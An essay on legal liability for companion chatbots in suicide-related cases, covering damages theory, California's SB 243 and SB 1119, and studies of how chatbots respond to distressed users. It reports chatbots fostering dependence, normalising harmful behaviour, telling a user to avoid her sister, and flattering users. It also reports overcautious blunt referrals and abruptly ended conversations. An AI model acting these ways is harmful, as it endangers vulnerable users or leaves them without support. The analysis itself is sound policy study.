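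A doctor might have to choose between two treatments, one with a 10% chance of causing a $5,000 harm and the other with a 10% chance of causing a $4,000 harm. The average harm per patient is $500 for the first and $400 for the second, so if she carelessly picks the first, she adds an average of $100 in harm. But she has to pay the full $5,000 whenever the harm occurs, which averages $500 per patient, five times the harm her carelessness added. Porat would have her pay $1,000 when the harm occurs, which averages $100 per patient.

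Porat's principle would also apply when the reduced risk is to someone else. In the earlier example, the safeguard's false alarms would cause one death. Leaving the safeguard out causes two deaths and prevents that one, so the net loss is one life. Under current law the company would owe $10 million for each of the two deaths, if the earlier valuation is also the measure of damages. Under Porat's principle it would owe each family $5 million.

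One argument for his view is that a company that pays for every death its design causes, and gets no credit for the deaths it prevents, has a reason to choose whichever design produces fewer lawsuits. Relatives of someone who died after the safeguard cut off a conversation may never connect the two events, so they may never sue. But if courts applied the law perfectly, a careful company would owe nothing and could ignore the size of the damages. The size matters when companies expect courts to make mistakes, or can't be sure that their own staff will always take enough care.

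The obvious objection is that grieving families would bear losses for other people's benefit. Porat and Posner answer it with their example of the driver rushing to the hospital, in which the pedestrian's injuries cost 100 and the passenger gains 80. The driver could pay the pedestrian the full 100 and then recover 80 from the passenger, leaving the driver with the net loss of 20 and the pedestrian fully compensated. They point out that courts already do something similar with financial losses. When a contractor's mistake led Iowa's Medicaid program to overpay a health provider, the state could recover the money from the contractor, and the contractor could recover it from the provider.

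This works when everyone knows who benefited. Nobody could identify the person who would have died if the safeguard had cut off a conversation, and charging that person for surviving would be grotesque. So a chatbot company could get credit for the people it helped only by paying the injured less.

Supporters of corrective justice disagree more deeply with Porat. They think a tort case should make a wrongdoer repair the loss he caused to a particular person. On this view, the pedestrian's claim is for what the driver did to her, and the passenger's survival doesn't repair any of her loss. Porat accepts that this concern may best explain why courts refuse to reduce damages, at least in some cases. A jury also may not add other people's injuries to Dana's damages, so it is hard to see why it should subtract other people's benefits from them.

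Porat and Posner would like courts to subtract benefits more often, but they think courts are generally right to be reluctant, partly because benefits can be difficult to measure. They also warn that gains and losses which seem to cancel out may leave other harm behind. If a chief executive lies about finding gold, people who buy the company's shares lose exactly what the sellers gain, but investors who can't trust such announcements will be slower to put money into any company.

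Their most important condition is that the wrongful act must have made the benefit more likely. If an ambulance would have taken the passenger to the hospital just as fast, the driver deserves no credit for saving him. Dana's company fails this test, since the safer version would have helped the same 5,000 people. Even under Porat and Posner's proposal, it would have to pay her in full.

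## Would more liability cost more lives than it saves?

Making Dana's company pay her in full would also affect how other companies design their chatbots. Miers and Yeh fear that it would make the chatbots worse, and claim that the threat of lawsuits would hurt more people in distress than it protects. Their argument is about rules and doesn't excuse the reply Dana got.

### How fear of lawsuits could hurt users

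The argument starts from the fact that nobody can reliably predict suicide. Masnick writes on Techdirt that about half the people who die by suicide deny suicidal intent to their doctors in the weeks before. Miers and Yeh say that lawmakers still expect chatbot companies to prevent suicide, and that a company therefore risks liability for any conversation that someone later links to harm.

A company that can't tell which conversations are dangerous will protect itself in all of them. It may refer people to the 988 crisis line when they haven't mentioned suicide, or end the conversation. Miers and Yeh say that an unwanted hotline number makes some people feel ashamed or more hopeless and frustrates others who already know about it. By contrast, the suicide-prevention training program Question, Persuade, Refer teaches people to build trust and talk openly before offering help. *The case for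 treating adults as adults*, from the free-speech group FIRE, also warns that if the lawsuits succeed, companies will treat every adult as if they were on suicide watch.

Miers and Yeh also expect companies to invest less in detecting distress, because any feature for people in crisis could lead to a lawsuit. They suggest legal protection like that which Section 230 gives websites. Masnick explains the comparison with a 1995 New York case. The court held that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for its users' posts because it moderated them. A service therefore faced less legal risk if it didn't moderate at all. Congress passed Section 230 the next year, partly to remove that incentive.

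The comparison with Prodigy has some weaknesses. Prodigy was sued over what a user posted, whereas a chatbot writes its own replies. A chatbot company also can't avoid lawsuits by having no safeguards, since families can sue over the harmful replies. And Section 230 protects websites that ignore dangerous posts as well as those that remove them, so a shield copied from it would protect companies that made no effort to prevent harm. Masnick wants a narrower shield for "thoughtful, helpful mental health support", but someone would have to decide which companies qualify.

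Negligence law requires companies to take reasonable care, not to predict suicide. Most of the families complain about what a chatbot told someone who had already described his distress. A company may still worry that jurors who know the outcome will find fault with a reasonable reply, and even winning in court is expensive.

### What California's law requires

The main example for these critics is SB 243, California's companion-chatbot law. Their descriptions differ from the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in several ways:

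| Critics' description | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| Miers and Yeh: companies must halt mental-health conversations unless they have a protocol for suicidal ideation | Without a protocol, a companion chatbot may not talk to users about anything |
| Techdirt: chatbots will respond to "any hint of emotional distress" with crisis numbers or by cutting off the conversation | A chatbot must refer users to crisis services if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm, and it may keep talking |
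| Techdirt: a company faces liability if anyone later links a conversation to harm | A person can sue only over an injury that results from a violation |

The law covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not on what its maker built it for, so the law probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. An injured user can recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus attorney's fees. Complying with the law doesn't protect a company from an ordinary negligence claim.

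The critics have a stronger argument about how companies might react. SB 243 requires a protocol for "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content", and a nervous company could take that as a reason to avoid the subject. From July 2027, companies must also report each year on their protocols to "prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation". Read literally, that would rule out asking a user whether she is thinking about suicide, which clinicians want chatbots to do. The only number in the annual report is how many crisis referrals the company issued.

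### When a user refuses a referral

*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) found signs that chatbots became less insistent on hotlines as lawsuits and state laws multiplied. If fear of lawsuits makes chatbots push hotlines, they should have become more insistent. In September 2026, the researchers ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each suggestion of outside help up to ten times and then changed the subject to medieval history.

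Every conversation included a referral, almost always in the first reply, but the chatbots differed greatly in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through all ten. The researchers tested two consecutive versions of five chatbots, and the newer version always stopped sooner. The two newer OpenAI models stopped about twice as soon as their predecessors. All but the three most persistent chatbots offered to keep talking in at least 82% of their replies after a refusal.

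These results count against the prediction but don't refute it. The researchers can't say why the newer versions behaved differently, and those versions might have given up even sooner without the lawsuits. The tests used the underlying models, without the hidden instructions and extra safety layers that companies may add to their apps. Miers and Yeh object most to chatbots giving hotline numbers to people who are merely sad, but the study can't show how often this happens because every simulated user expressed at least a wish to be dead.

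The study also found that only 2% of the 8,818 replies urging users to get outside help included a question about what was stopping them. Changing the number of referrals wouldn't fix this. Someone who is afraid of the police needs a different answer from someone who thinks her problem is too small to bother anyone with, and a chatbot that doesn't ask has no basis for choosing between those answers. The chatbots that stopped making referrals soonest were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage dependence.

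### Do referrals drive people away?

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* reports a survey of 202 American adults who had recent mental-health problems and had used a chatbot for emotional support. A chatbot had suggested professional or crisis help to 89% of them, and most of those people thought chatbots should do this. But of those who had received generic or repetitive replies, 64% thought chatbots should not give them.

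The researchers also asked participants to rank six possible replies to someone thinking about suicide. Participants ranked acknowledging what the person had said and then showing crisis resources highest, ahead of showing the resources immediately. Miers and Yeh are therefore right that bluntness matters, but most of these users welcomed a referral if the chatbot first acknowledged what they had said.

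People at higher risk were less keen on referrals. The researchers used the rankings to score how strongly each person preferred crisis resources or a transfer to a human over continued conversation, with zero meaning no preference. The average was 1.30 among people without suicidal thoughts in the past year, 0.54 among those with them, and 0.07 among those with two or more signs of high risk. Some respondents had practical reasons to avoid professionals. One worried that if they were hospitalized, nobody could watch their husband, who had Alzheimer's.

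The same survey also supports a strong argument against leaving companies alone. People with suicidal thoughts reported about the same benefits from chatbots as other participants, but more harm. Two-thirds of those who had actively thought about killing themselves said a chatbot had normalized harmful behavior, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief, compared with 44% of those who had not.

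Referrals may fail mainly because people ignore them. The survey found no link between receiving a suggestion of professional or crisis help and contacting a professional. But when a chatbot suggested a friend, relative or peer, people had about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted. A single survey can't show that the suggestion caused the contact, since people with close friends may get more such suggestions. Still, the finding on professional help fits the evidence, also cited by Nepal and colleagues, that few people call a crisis number they see online. Since 988 itself seems to save lives, getting more people to call could matter a great deal.

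Neither study measured whether an unwanted referral makes people stop confiding in a chatbot, or whether they are then more likely to die. The case against liability depends on both. Suppose that fear of lawsuits leads a company to fix replies that would have caused 40 deaths a year, but also to adopt a blunt script that drives away 200,000 distressed users. The effect on lives depends on how much the chatbot had been protecting those users:

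| Reduction in each user's yearly risk of suicide from using the chatbot | Lives lost because users leave | Lives saved by safer replies | Net effect of liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 40 | 20 saved |
| 2 in 10,000 | 40 | 40 | None |
| 3 in 10,000 | 60 | 40 | 20 lost |

Only a very large trial could detect the smallest of these reductions. Miers and Yeh's argument about rules therefore depends on the same missing figure as the claim that chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause. It also depends on how many users leave and how many dangerous replies the company fixes, and nobody has measured those either.

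### What fear of lawsuits does to doctors

There is better evidence from medicine about how much liability changes behavior. Doctors who fear lawsuits may order unnecessary tests or avoid difficult patients, which researchers call defensive medicine. In 2005 the health-law researcher David Studdert and his colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties that attract many lawsuits. Of these doctors, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by avoiding patients with complex problems. For a chatbot, the rough equivalents are giving a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it and ending a difficult conversation.

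Comparisons of how doctors actually treat patients suggest a smaller effect. In a 2019 article, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber used a rule that barred active-duty members of the US military, but not their families, from suing over treatment in military hospitals. They estimated that removing the threat of a lawsuit cut spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Fear of lawsuits seems to cause some waste, as Miers and Yeh would expect, but much less than the 93% might suggest.

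Other research suggests that weaker liability can make patients less safe. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five states that limited malpractice damages in the early 2000s and found that preventable injuries in hospitals generally became more common afterward. The military study found no such harm, so the evidence on safety is mixed.

Chatbot companies could react more strongly to liability than doctors do, because adding a hotline number to a reply costs almost nothing. But a company loses business when its chatbot annoys people, so it also has a commercial reason to keep them talking. Lawsuits would do the most good where a company keeps a dangerous design for that reason, as Dana's company did.

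### What lawsuits can improve

The usual argument for liability is that it makes companies pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. The company behind Dana's chatbot benefited from longer conversations, while she paid the hospital bills. It has little financial reason to switch to the safer version unless it has to compensate people like her. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for safer technology, argues that AI companies won't make the necessary changes unless someone holds them accountable. It favors the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill that would let people of any age sue over harm from AI products.

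Lawsuits can also force companies to hand over internal documents. In court filings unsealed in November 2025, US school districts alleged that Meta had stopped an internal study after finding that people who gave up Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said it had stopped because the study's method was flawed. Outsiders can debate which account is right only because the documents came out. A liability shield that ended cases at the start would keep similar research by chatbot companies private, although a confidential settlement can do the same.

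In principle, a company could also be liable for a badly designed refusal. For example, a chatbot might encourage a man to confide in it for months, then end the conversation as soon as he mentions suicide. His family could argue that the design made him dependent and then left him worse off. If the chatbot gave him no crisis referral, the company would probably have violated SB 243 as well.

But such cases will be rare. A family has much more to sue over when the transcript is full of encouragement than when the conversation just stops, and the company could describe the refusal as a mere failure to rescue. So Miers and Yeh have good reason to fear that lawsuits will push companies toward saying too little.

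### Changes that came after lawsuits

Companies have made several safety changes soon after families sued. Character.AI announced new protections, including a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line, on the day Megan Garcia's lawsuit over her son's death became public in October 2024. A year later, the company said it would stop letting anyone under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, the month after the Raines sued.

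The timing doesn't prove that the lawsuits caused these changes. Journalists, regulators and lawmakers were also pressing the companies, and OpenAI had already withdrawn its most sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before the Raines' lawsuit. If the lawsuits contributed, they seem to have had both effects people predict. Excluding minors from open-ended conversations is close to the retreat Miers and Yeh warn about. Parental controls, and OpenAI's later option for adults to name a trusted contact, gave users more ways to reach other people.

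### Protection that a company has to earn

Lawmakers could take a middle course between ordinary liability and a complete shield by giving some legal protection to companies whose chatbots pass an independent test. A draft of California's SB 813, posted by Plural Policy, would have had courts presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still rebut that presumption and win by proving that the developer had been careless. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 in September 2026. According to the California Senate, the law sets up a voluntary system for independent organizations to assess AI systems.

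This kind of protection would address much of Miers and Yeh's complaint, because a company would know in advance what it had to do. But the test would have to check more than whether a chatbot refers a suicidal user to help, since all 17 chatbots in the Nepal study would pass that. A better test would include refusals, long conversations and abrupt endings, and companies would have to repeat it for every new version.

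Some states already require more than a referral. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws that states had passed by September. All twelve require companies to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. Oregon's law, which takes effect in 2027, also requires companies to use clinical expertise to decide how a chatbot should respond if someone keeps expressing such thoughts after receiving crisis resources. The 17 chatbots differed most at this stage of the conversation.

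### Compensation and reporting without a fight over fault

Another option is a no-fault fund, like the one for vaccine injuries. Virginia has had such a fund for certain severe birth injuries since the 1980s, and families who qualify generally can't sue the doctor or hospital. No state appears to have created one for chatbots.

The way companies pay into the fund would affect how they treat users. If each paid the same amount per user, a careless company would pay no more than a careful one. If payments rose with the number of claims, companies would have a reason to improve their replies, but also to avoid people in distress. The fund would reduce legal costs, but companies would still be tempted to turn people away.

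Compulsory incident reporting could reveal patterns that no single family can see, though it wouldn't compensate anyone. The PolicyRisk page *VA SB796 2027* describes a Virginia bill that would make companies report certain incidents to the state's attorney general. The bill would also require companies to make reasonable efforts to notify emergency services or the police if they knew that a user was in imminent danger. Miers and Yeh would object to involving the police, because fear of an unwanted intervention already keeps people from seeking help. Lawmakers could require incident reports without requiring companies to contact the police.

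States can also enforce safety rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* explains that New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from a company that violates its companion-chatbot law, which requires crisis referrals. A company without safeguards can therefore face a fine before anyone is hurt, but the money helps pay for suicide prevention and doesn't go to injured users.

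Congress was still considering its own approach in the fall of 2026. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025) warned that a vague duty of care might lead companies to overcorrect and make chatbots harder for everyone to use. A duty that spelled out what companies must do would reduce that risk.

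### Rules for children

California has gone furthest in spelling out such duties for children. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported it. Most of its requirements begin in July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), companies that allow children to use their companion chatbots must assess the risks before releasing a new version and later undergo independent safety audits. They must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm or discouraging a child from telling an appropriate adult about a safety concern, both of which Adam's parents allege ChatGPT did.

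A child harmed by a violation of the main safety rules can sue, as can a parent on the child's behalf. If a company knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must keep the relevant records for at least three years, which would help families and researchers find out what the chatbot said. If a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. The company can choose the crisis line at that stage, which matters for a child who is afraid of a parent, although Lecher describes alerting parents as compulsory.

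Other parts of the law carry the risk that Miers and Yeh describe. By default, companies must limit children to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change those limits. The text makes no exception for a child in crisis. Most of the young people in RAND's survey who asked chatbots for emotional help had told no one, so many of them may not have a parent's account linked to theirs. The limit might lead some of these children to go to bed or turn to their parents, and leave others alone at a very bad moment. The law requires companies to test whether children and parents can find and use the required safety features, but not to study what children do when their hour runs out.

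Age limits also leave adults out. In six of the seven lawsuits that the Center for Humane Technology describes, the person harmed was an adult. A company that can't determine a user's age must apply the child protections to everyone, but users it identifies as adults get only SB 243's more basic safeguards. Adults can choose for themselves how long to talk, but because Dana was an adult, a chatbot could tell her to avoid her sister without breaking the specific rule in Adam's Law that protects users under 18.
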